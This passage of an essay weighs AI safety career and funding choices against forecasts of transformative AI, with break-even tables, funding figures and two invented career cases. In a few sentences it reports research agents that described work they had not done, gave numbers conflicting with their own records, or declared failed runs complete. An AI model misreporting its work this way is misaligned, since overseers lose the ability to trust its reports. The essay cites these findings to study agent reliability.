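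Two other assumptions make the degree look worse than it should. The first is that the student is as effective in her first week at an entry-level job as in her eighth year. In practice, most new employees spend much of their first two years learning. The second is that the degree stops helping her at the end of 2036, because by then employers will care more about the rest of her record.

If she would be only half as effective in 2027 and 2028, the loss from missing those years with the threefold multiplier falls from 45 to 22.5. That is still more than 18, so starting work remains the better choice. If the 40% gain also continues after 2036, with the later years at a third of their original weight, the benefit of the degree rises from 18 to about 23.3, which makes the degree slightly better even with the threefold multiplier. The article's conclusion is therefore not settled for a student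 who expects to learn slowly in her first job and to use the degree for decades.

The article usefully distinguishes training for a later date from doing research for one. A graduate with a master's degree can work on whatever turns out to matter in 2035, but researchers who aim their work at 2035 have to guess now what the technology and politics will look like, and may guess wrong. Both the graduate and the research will also face more competition in later years.

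The writer took a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and probably won't return, but doesn't tell everyone to do the same. Multiplier's article suggests that the AI safety field may already divide its effort in roughly the way the adjusted weights imply. In that case, the method gives some individuals a reason to change their plans, but doesn't give the whole field a reason to shift its effort towards earlier dates.

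### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers could measure, at least roughly.

| Question | Evidence that would help | How the answer would affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does work for early dates stay useful? | Follow up safety projects from 2020 to 2022 and record which results people still use | Frequent reuse would support Greenblatt |
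| How fast will other people's effort grow? | Count safety staff and government spending every year | Faster growth favours preparing for early dates now |
| How soon can money produce useful work? | Measure the time from grant to first results, and have outsiders judge their quality | A short lag would weaken the advice to funders to look towards 2035 |
| Is the safety community losing influence? | Record which outside proposals AI companies adopt each year | A decline favours early dates |
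| Is China catching up? | Track its chip production and the gap between Chinese and American models | A likely Chinese lead lowers the value of later dates on Forethought's assumptions |

A small team could follow up old safety projects in a few months, although they would need some judgement to decide whether a paper still influences current work. Finding a trend in the kinds of proposals companies adopt would take several years, and by then the earliest scenarios would have either happened or not.

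Other questions are factual but hard to test in advance. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed if automated research had arrived in 2045 instead of 2027. METR's measurements at Anthropic of how much AI speeds up research now can help test claims about rapid progress after automation, but not whether progress would be slower if automation came much later.

The disagreement between Taylor and MacAskill about *V* is partly moral. They might agree on who would hold power in 2045 and still disagree about how close that future comes to the best one, because MacAskill thinks the range of good enough values may be narrow. Better forecasts won't resolve that disagreement, but the two could still agree on which date to prepare for, since a factor that lowers *V* equally at every date doesn't change how the dates compare.

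The leverage multiplier is the easiest number to improve. Coefficient Giving could repeat its 2024 survey and ask researchers and officials directly how much more an hour of their work would achieve if the crucial decisions came before 2029. The answers would still be opinions, but the student in the article only needs to know whether the multiplier is above or below 1.2, so people who put it at two would give her the same advice as people who put it at ten.

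## What will cheap AI labour make obsolete?

Some slow investments could lose most of their value before transformative AI arrives, because AI will do the same work cheaply. A student may plan to spend six years learning to survey a literature and write analysis code, then find in the third year that anyone can rent those skills by the hour. Other investments are safer because they produce things AI can't easily supply, such as a seat on a committee or a minister's trust in an adviser she has known for ten years.

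### The case for leaving questions to later AI

*Which questions can't we punt?*, a post from researchers at Forethought, applies this argument to AI strategy, the study of how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI. To punt a question is to leave it for later. Strategy researchers have more open questions than time, but at some point AI will give the world at least 100 times as much capacity for this research. The post roughly estimates that this will happen five years from now, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Work done today on a question that nobody has to answer before then would add only about 1% to the total work eventually done on it, so researchers should study what decision-makers need to know sooner.

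On this view, researchers should mostly postpone questions such as how to divide distant galaxies, what laws would let people live alongside superintelligent agents, and what exact terms to offer a misaligned AI. They should keep working on which checks and balances will fail as AI spreads, whether AI could seek power before it becomes superintelligent, and which kinds of work society should automate first. The post still recommends a brief first look at most of the postponed questions, in case AI help comes late.

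The argument also means that some careers have to pay off sooner. A plan to do strategy research has to pay off before AI can do that research, which may be years before transformative AI arrives. If the median estimate for when AI can do the research is five years away, rather than Ord's median of 12 years for transformative AI, the break-even figure for a ten-year plan rises from 1.8 to 4.

### Ord's reply

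Ord accepted the argument for any topic that is certain to receive 100 times as much work in time. He doubted that people can be certain about many topics. If *p* is the chance that AI does the work in time, and returns are logarithmic, the value of working on the topic now falls to roughly:

value left = (1 − p) + p / 100

| Chance that AI does the work in time | Value left | How much better the topic must otherwise be |
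|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 51% | 2 times |
| 90% | 11% | 9 times |
| 95% | 6% | 17 times |
| 99% | 2% | 50 times |

A 50% chance that AI will take over a topic halves the expected value of working on it. But a person's best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as their best on another, so many people should keep working on a topic that AI might take over. Ord concluded that the chance of AI taking over should influence the choice of topic without ruling topics out.

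He thinks the chance rarely exceeds 90%, for three reasons. People outside the AI companies may lack access to the best systems. The world may need the analysis earlier than expected, because ideas take time to spread, as the case for limiting missile defence did. AI's abilities are also uneven, so it may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy or strategy.

Ord also applied this to a whole field. With logarithmic returns, and ignoring the small second term, the value of one more hour on a topic is proportional to (1 − p) divided by the hours already spent, where p is the chance that AI takes over the topic. The best plan makes this value equal across topics. If two topics are equally important, and AI has a 50% chance of taking over one and no chance of taking over the other, a group of 15 researchers should put five on the first and ten on the second. A topic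 with a 90% chance should still get a tenth as much work as one that AI will never take over, which is more than the brief first look that the post recommended.

A co-author of the post agreed with the mathematics but thought that chances above 90% were reasonable for some questions. For example, someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that people would think much more about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The co-author also argued that researchers should ask how much they could achieve in the cases where AI help doesn't come. If work has three times as much leverage in those cases, even a 90% chance of help leaves about 30% of its value. Ord agreed that this method was correct and suggested a simple way to apply it, by planning each late-stage project as if no AI advice will arrive in time.

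### What AI could do in research by late 2026

In 2024, the researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* all expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. That forecast has held up fairly well so far, though the automation of coding has advanced quickly.

By their own measures, AI companies are quickly handing more of their work to AI. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) said the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced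 an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. None of these figures measures whether AI can decide what to study.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on a type of model that analyses tables of data. They gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would when reviewing for a conference.

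The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own. Both reviewers still rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

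The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now several months old, so newer tests matter more.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in computational science in *Into the Unknown*. They asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of the scientists' own papers and to list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, and none of the resulting 135 papers met every condition. 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that conflicted with its own records.

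The newest models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers and GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, while most agents passed on none. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the automated judge. Requiring a paper to meet every condition is also a strict standard, and a human team might miss one.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), another study from October, tested only the choice of experiments. Six models proposed small experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing, and other agents ran all 415. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices beat a random pick, but the study could not show that they beat whichever experiment the model had written down first. The auditors might share the models' blind spots, and experiments that had to run within 45 minutes are a narrow test of taste. Kanke also cites a METR assessment that found no evidence that any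 of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

These failures are compatible with METR's November estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, because people can choose the questions while agents do the engineering. But if people still have to do a tenth of the work on each project, they can finish at most ten times as many projects, even if AI does the rest instantly. For a hundredfold increase from the same people, their share must fall to 1%. The case for leaving questions to later AI therefore depends on automating most of the judgement too, and agents did that part badly in these studies.

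Strategy could also be automated too late. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter discussing the study by Kirgis and colleagues, notes that AI may not need to do open-ended research to improve itself. Companies might achieve most of that improvement with tasks that a computer can score. AI would then advance very fast while still being poor at advising people how to respond, which is the case Ord worries about.

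### What becomes cheap and what stays scarce

80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* is the best guide to which skills will last. Its 2025 description of AI's abilities is out of date, but its reasons why some human work will survive mostly concern law and people's preferences, which change more slowly than AI's abilities. The table draws on those reasons and on the research tests.

| Asset | Outlook | Main reason |
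|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a literature | Cheap | Models learn from written text and can search for what they lack |
| Coding | Cheap | A computer can check the result, which makes training easier |
| Drafting | Mostly cheap | Models have many examples to learn from, though both reviewers found the agents' papers very hard to read |
| Routine analysis | Cheap | The tasks are short and often have clear answers |
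| Office and legal authority | Scarce | Someone must be legally responsible, and citizens want people to make the decisions |
| Trust and relationships | Scarce | They depend on years of dealings between particular people |
| A record of sound judgement | Scarce for now | Important decisions take years to prove right or wrong |
| Bargaining power of AI company staff | Lost | Companies will need them less once AI does the research |

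Even the scarce assets may lose their value. 80,000 Hours points out that most couples would prefer live musicians at their wedding but play a recording because it is cheaper. An official could keep her title but approve whatever her AI adviser suggests. AI systems could also build their own track records of good judgement, especially in forecasting events that happen within a few months.

The effect on each slow strategy depends on its mix of these assets. A career in government leads to authority and relationships, so senior posts should keep their value. But they may become harder to reach, because junior staff often learn by drafting and doing routine analysis, which AI could do instead. 80,000 Hours expects entry-level office jobs to suffer first and organisations to become top-heavy. That would favour people who are already mid-career. In research, the technical skills learned in a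 doctorate are losing value faster than the ability to judge which results to believe, which students learn from a good supervisor.

Courses for decision-makers will lose value if they mainly teach facts. A judge who wants to understand the economics of a case, or a senator's aide who wants a new model explained, can increasingly ask an AI. Senators' offices will still need someone they trust to tell them when the AI is wrong. Fellowships in Washington could supply such people, but fellows have to earn that trust first, which is a reason for them to start before the offices rely on AI advice.

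Field-builders' training programmes mainly produce junior researchers, whose tasks AI will take over first. Experienced researchers, whom employers already struggle to find, should become more valuable because each could direct many agents. But they all start as juniors, so if a field stopped training juniors and automation then stalled, it would eventually run out of experienced researchers.

Research agendas may gain the most value. Anyone can now generate a long list of possible experiments, so a list alone is worth little. An agenda that ranks its problems and states exactly what would count as a solution is worth more, because AI agents could start on it the same day. The people who wrote it would no longer need $1 million a year to persuade each established scientist to change topic slightly.

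### Preparing to use AI labour

If AI labour will soon do much of the work, arranging to use it well becomes a valuable investment. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes doing this for "macrostrategy", its term for big-picture thinking about how humanity should handle advanced AI. Forethought thinks that getting useful AI help with such questions even three to six months sooner could matter a great deal. Its suggestions include:

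- writing a detailed plan for increasing the output of this research a hundredfold
- securing computing power in advance, and early access to new models
- being ready to spend well over $100 million on running those models
- training managers to get good work out of the latest systems
- getting informal commitments from decision-makers to consider the results
- collecting examples and ratings of good reasoning, to train and test models

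These steps address Ord's three doubts, though none is certain to work. Contracts and money could help with the lack of access, commitments from decision-makers could help ideas spread faster, and better training data could improve the skills in which AI lags. But a company in a close race might keep its best model for itself despite its promises, and a minister can forget an informal commitment. Producing the training data would also take a lot of labour. Forethought praises one existing set of rated arguments but thinks training would probably need dozens of times as many human ratings.

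Some safety groups have begun on a smaller scale. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper for Kirgis and colleagues, writes in his notes that one group is spending millions more on computing power for safety research, and that two others, LASR and FAR, have early schemes to automate their projects. These reports are second-hand, and there are no results yet.

Other investments have to be made before AI takes over the work. Forethought suggests that researchers at AI companies form a coalition that refuses to work on any company or government project that crosses certain red lines, such as helping someone seize power. Their threat to refuse is strong only while employers need them. Physical preparation also has to start early, because it takes time however good the advice is. One reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* gave the example of building systems to detect and defend against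 new diseases.

### Who will judge the output?

Some people argue instead that cheap AI labour will make slowly built expertise more valuable, because someone has to set the agents' tasks and decide which results to believe. An agent's confident tone doesn't show that its results are right. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in one test 641 of 849 failed runs still ended with a message saying the work was complete.

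Good judgement matters more as output grows. Suppose agents write 100 papers, and 10 of them are good. An expert accepts nine of the good papers and rejects 95% of the bad ones, so about two-thirds of the papers she accepts are good. A novice also accepts nine good papers but rejects only 70% of the bad ones, so he accepts 27 bad papers and a quarter of his selection is good.

People may need to do some research themselves to learn to recognise a good answer, which is a reason to work on some questions that AI will later answer better. One reader of *Which questions can't we punt?* compared this to hiring, which is easier for someone who knows how to do the job. 80,000 Hours expects expert oversight to become more valuable, but warns that the standard for expertise will keep rising. It advises people to pursue expertise only if they can reach the front of their field quickly and stay there,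 and to be cautious about starting long training such as a doctorate.

AI could take over the judging as well. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it buried the most serious ones among minor complaints, and the agents gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the automated reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything. Testing it on the human authors' own papers would be an easy way to find out.

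## How should a person, a funder and a community divide their effort?

People can agree on when transformative AI will arrive, how much leverage each date offers and what AI labour will replace, and still be right to choose different plans. They have different resources to divide, and some can spread them across several possibilities much more easily than others.

### Why the three choosers differ

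A person can pursue only one or two serious plans at a time, and completing 30% of a doctorate doesn't give her 30% of the benefit. Her skills and the offers she has may also matter more to her choice than the AI forecast.

A funder can back hundreds of plans at once but may not be able to spend money both quickly and well. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that staff time is the main limit on the foundation's impact. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking or giving grants, the foundation has 70 staff working on AI safety and expects to give $1 billion in 2026, about $14 million per staff member. Grantees also need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving thinks money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

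A community can let its members specialise. Suppose an experienced official can produce 10 units of useful work a year for either early or late arrival, while a student can produce 1 unit for early arrival or 8 for late. If both split their time equally between the two, they produce 5.5 units for early arrival and 9 for late. If the student works only on late arrival and the official spends nine-tenths of her time on early arrival, they produce 9 units for each.

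But a community has no manager, so if hundreds of people read the same article and each decides that early arrival is neglected, together they may overcorrect. Large funders are better placed to prevent this. In a discussion under *Whether you have a 5-10 year timeline or a 15-20 year timeline*, one participant with fairly short timelines still wanted funders to hedge for long ones, for example by paying for AI safety work in China.

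### Delaney's 30th percentile

Delaney sorts strategies by the AI timelines they suit. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if transformative AI arrives very soon, and work on US government policy matters on nearly all timelines. Policy work in China and in middle powers matters more if transformative AI arrives later. Building career capital and growing the AI safety community also suit medium to long timelines.

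He shares many of his reasons for favouring one date over another with Greenblatt, Ord and Forethought, but adds an argument he calls *firefighting*. If someone thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may come from unusually early arrival of transformative AI. Suppose early, medium and late arrival are equally likely and carry a 20%, 4% and 1% risk of catastrophe respectively. Early arrival then accounts for 80% of the total risk.

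People who think transformative AI will almost certainly lead to disaster if it arrives early may prefer to prepare for later arrival dates on which success is possible. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs".

He also argues that if transformative AI arrives late, people will have time to change their plans, though he concedes that some work, such as building a community, is too slow to leave until the end. Politics might also improve with time, if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation. The White House accord of September 2026 is weak evidence against that premise, because the accord is voluntary.

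Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines a bit stronger and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, that date is early 2029, about a year before his median. In Ord's, it is roughly 2033, five years before his median.

Someone who shared Ord's forecast and followed the rule literally would reject a plan that matures in 2034, even though it has about a two-thirds chance of being in time. Delaney acknowledges that in theory people should weigh their impact across every possible date. The 30th percentile is best used as a reminder to lean somewhat towards earlier dates. He also thinks staff at leading AI companies and officials in key posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all share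 the same forecast.

### What would justify 70%, 15% and 15%?

The reader who disputed Lawsen's model of doctorates suggested that if short (under ten years), medium and longer timelines are equally likely, it might be best for the community to allocate something like 70% of its people to short timelines and 15% to each of the others. The reader's reason was that the community can have more impact if timelines are short. The numbers were only an illustration, but we can work out what would make them correct.

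Suppose work for one scenario is useless in the others, and returns are logarithmic. The best share for each scenario is then proportional to:

probability × leverage

Here leverage means the benefit of doubling the work done for a scenario. If the scenarios are equally likely, the proposed split is right when short timelines offer about 4.7 times as much leverage as each of the others (70/15). If returns grow with the square root of the work done, a ratio of about 2.2 is enough. If returns do not diminish, everyone should work on the best scenario.

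Multiplier gives leverage multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3. Applying them to equal thirds with logarithmic returns produces a similar split of 69%, 23% and 8%. This is weak support because the multipliers are guesses about different periods.

Future labour can justify the same split even if leverage is equal across the scenarios. If 100 people work now, and others will later add the equivalent of 55 people each to the medium and long scenarios, a 70/15/15 split today gives all three scenarios a total of 70. A field growing at 20% a year would add far more than that within a decade. On this reasoning, nearly everyone should now prepare for short timelines, except people whose work for later dates can't wait. The proposal's 30% for the medium and long scenarios is therefore reasonable if about 30% of the community's best projects are slow and have to start now, such as founding a field in China.

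The probabilities have probably changed too, because the proposal dates from 2023 and many forecasters now think transformative AI is more likely than not to arrive within ten years. Someone who gives 60% to short timelines and 20% to each of the other two scenarios, and keeps the leverage ratio of 4.7, should put 88% of their effort into short timelines and 6% into each of the others. The short-timelines share should fall if later scenarios offer more leverage, as Forethought thinks they may for people trying to improve the future after AI arrives.

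### How the field divides its money now

Published figures show who gives the money much more clearly than when it will produce results. The first four rows come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that it may count some money twice.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
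| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Seven smaller funders (sum) | $64 million | At least $80 million |

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the expected total, so its choices largely set the community's split. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. It has not published a breakdown of these totals by type of work or by how long the work takes to produce results. One of its AI teams, which Claire Zabel launched last year, plans for transformative AI within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a subject and plan for a range of possible dates.

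Outsiders can't easily work out the breakdown. Manifund (2026) counted 88 grants worth $287 million for 2026 in two of the foundation's public funds, less than a third of the $1 billion the foundation expects to commit. The database omits the foundation's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

A quickly approved grant may also fund work that takes years. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The mathematicians will probably need years to learn the subject and produce results.

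EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, may publish better data. Its Transformative AI Fund opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. The fund will focus mainly on technical safety, governance and supporting work such as field-building. It has promised its first quarterly report by the end of the year, and its regular reports are meant to break grants down by cause. But it began with only about $1 million, enough for roughly seven grants of $150,000, so its early figures will be a poor guide to the whole field.

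The fund is itself following a fairly slow strategy. EA Funds expects newly rich AI investors and employees to donate far more in the coming years, and thinks the field has too few organisations to use the money, so it wants to help people found more now. This will work only if the donations arrive and there is time to spend them before transformative AI.

### Where people work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* labels each organisation by subject. Adding up its estimates for active technical organisations gives the following shares.

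| Work | Share of technical staff | Likely payoff lag |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, controlling, monitoring and securing AI systems, and language model safety | 35% | Mostly months to 2 years |
| Interpretability | 20% | Mixed |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 2% | Mostly 5 years or more |
| Other subjects, such as the safety of systems that learn by trial and error | 10% | Mixed |
| Miscellaneous, including the main training programmes | 34% | Unknown |

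The lags are rough judgements, and the list counts at least one organisation twice. Even so, very few people seem to do the kind of theory that might need a decade. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds a similar trend: foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The field has grown so much that a smaller share may still mean more people working on them.

The 489 non-technical staff on the list are harder to classify. About 16% work at advocacy groups, whose work can be fast, and most of the rest work at governance or research organisations that do both fast and slow work.

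In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey about where more effort should go. Advocacy, policy and governance were among their top choices, and technical safety research came tenth of 14. Their median date for AI able to automate more than 90% of jobs was 2033, and only 22% thought this was at least 50% likely by 2030. One critic said the organisers had mostly invited people from one intellectual cluster. The answers show what respondents wanted, which may differ from how the field spends its time.

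The scarcity of theorists fits Ord's worry that specialists are betting on transformative AI arriving early. The large number of people in training programmes is more consistent with Multiplier's suspicion that the split is about right. Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, encourages some technical and policy staff to consider moving into that work, which suggests at least one insider thinks it is still neglected.

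Nobody has the data to settle how effort should be divided. Coefficient Giving could easily provide some by recording, for each grant, when it expects the first useful results and whether those results would still matter if transformative AI arrived ten years later.

### Two people, one checklist

Suppose a 21-year-old graduates in mid-2027 with two offers. One is a computer science doctorate in a group that studies how to supervise language models, and the other is a junior job with a member of Congress who works on AI law. Her one research project so far went fairly well.

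The second case is a 43-year-old official who leads a government team advising ministers on AI testing. A leading AI company has offered him a senior policy post. Both cases are invented, and both people think there is a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years.

| Question | Student: doctorate | Student: policy job | Official: company | Official: stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
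| Payoff lag | 5.7 years, with some results sooner | About 1 year | About 6 months | None |
| Size of payoff | Very large for a few researchers | Moderate, more if the office writes a law | Large if he can delay a release | Large if ministers follow his advice |
| Chance of being in time | 45% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Value if late | Some, if people still check AI research | Some, through contacts in government | Little, if AI has replaced most staff | Some, since his office keeps its legal powers |
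| Transfer to other timelines | Better for late arrival | Useful for most dates | Best for early arrival | Useful for most dates |
| Reversibility | Easy to leave, hard to re-enter | Can apply for a doctorate later | Ethics rules may restrict his work if he returns | This offer may lapse |
| Personal fit | Does she enjoy research with no clear answer? | Can she write fast and accept compromise? | Would he oppose colleagues who hold shares? | Does he still have ministers' trust? |

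### The student's choice

The break-even rule needs adjusting here, because a doctoral student can do useful research along the way. Let *r* be the chance that AI has not arrived when she finishes, *s* the yearly value of her research as a student, and *M* the yearly value of her work afterwards. If a year in the policy job is worth 1 and the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the doctorate is better when:

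s × (1 − r) + M × r > 1

The table shows how large *M* must be. The last two rows use Multiplier's weights on different periods instead of a constant risk, and are calculated for a doctorate that ends at the start of 2033.

| Forecast or weights | Research before graduation worth 0 | Worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median 3 years away | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Median 5 years away | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Median 12 years away | 1.4 | 1.2 |
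| Multiplier, adjusted for leverage | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Multiplier, without the adjustment | 1.7 | 1.4 |

If the median forecast for transformative AI is five years away, the doctorate is the better choice only if it would make her at least 1.7 times as effective as she would be in the policy job. The true threshold is probably higher, because she would also gain skills and seniority in the job. One fairly good project isn't enough evidence that research would give her such an advantage. She should take the policy job, which also leaves her free to apply for a doctorate later.

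Better evidence of research talent would reverse this conclusion. If established researchers were already building on her project, and the supervisor had a record of helping students publish useful work in their second year, *s* might be close to 1 and she would give up little by doing the doctorate. Even without that evidence, the choice would be close if the median estimate for transformative AI were 12 years away, or if the policy job turned out to have nothing to do with AI.

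She might also look for a third option, such as a paid fellowship of six months or a year, to find out how good she is at research. EA Funds notes that some people settle for a doctorate or a safe job because they can't get funding for a project in time, so she should ask funders before the offers expire.

### The official's choice

The official already has influence where he is, so he is not choosing between a fast plan and a slow one. He needs to compare what he would do in each post with what the next-best person would do there. The numbers below are made up, and "early" means that AI automates its own research by the end of 2028.

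| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| What he adds at the company beyond the next candidate | 6 | 1 |
| What he adds in government beyond his successor | 2 | 3 |
| Net gain from moving | +4 | −2 |

Moving is better if the chance of early automation, q, is above one in three, the break-even point where 4q = 2(1 − q). Moving would be better under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, but staying would be better under Greenblatt's March estimate of about 25%.

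The quality of his successor matters as much as the date. If the government team would lose 5 units instead of 2 when he leaves in the early case, moving gains only 1 unit in that case, and the threshold rises to two in three. With a median of five years, he should stay unless he has a capable deputy and the company gives him real authority in writing, such as a say in whether it releases a model. He should move more readily if ministers have stopped listening to his team.

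The table leaves out the harm the company post could do. He might help the company win lighter regulation or develop AI faster, and owning its shares could affect his judgement. If he expects to spend most of his time lobbying against rules he now considers necessary, the post could do more harm than good on any forecast.

### When to review the decision

Both people should decide in advance when they will reconsider and what would change their minds. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter to someone with a strong plan, and that a plan which depends on every small change is probably too fragile. The checklist's test is whether new evidence moves a number past its threshold. The official should still stay if his estimate of the chance of early automation rises from 10% to 20%, but should reconsider if it rises from 30% to 40%.

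The best time to review a choice is just before it becomes hard to reverse. The student could review her decision shortly before she has to accept an offer in spring 2027, then again in autumn 2028, when she will have worked for a year and could apply for a doctorate starting in 2029. The official could review his before he resigns and, if he moves, again six months later. By then he should know whether the company has changed any decision because of his advice. He could give a friend outside the company a list of conditions under which he would leave, since he may find them harder to remember once he has a large salary.

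Funders can review most projects when grants come up for renewal. Coefficient Giving's recent grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI, for example, last two and three years. A funder that backs a ten-year project should promise not to drop it after one alarming forecast, or the project's leaders will struggle to hire people for long-term work.

If a date passes without transformative AI, slow plans do not automatically become better. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast put the chance of top-expert AI arriving within about four years at 50%. If it hasn't arrived by January 2029, and nothing else has changed his view, the chance that it arrives in the following four years is still 49% (35/72). The student would face almost the same odds, but she would be two years older and know much more about what she is good at.
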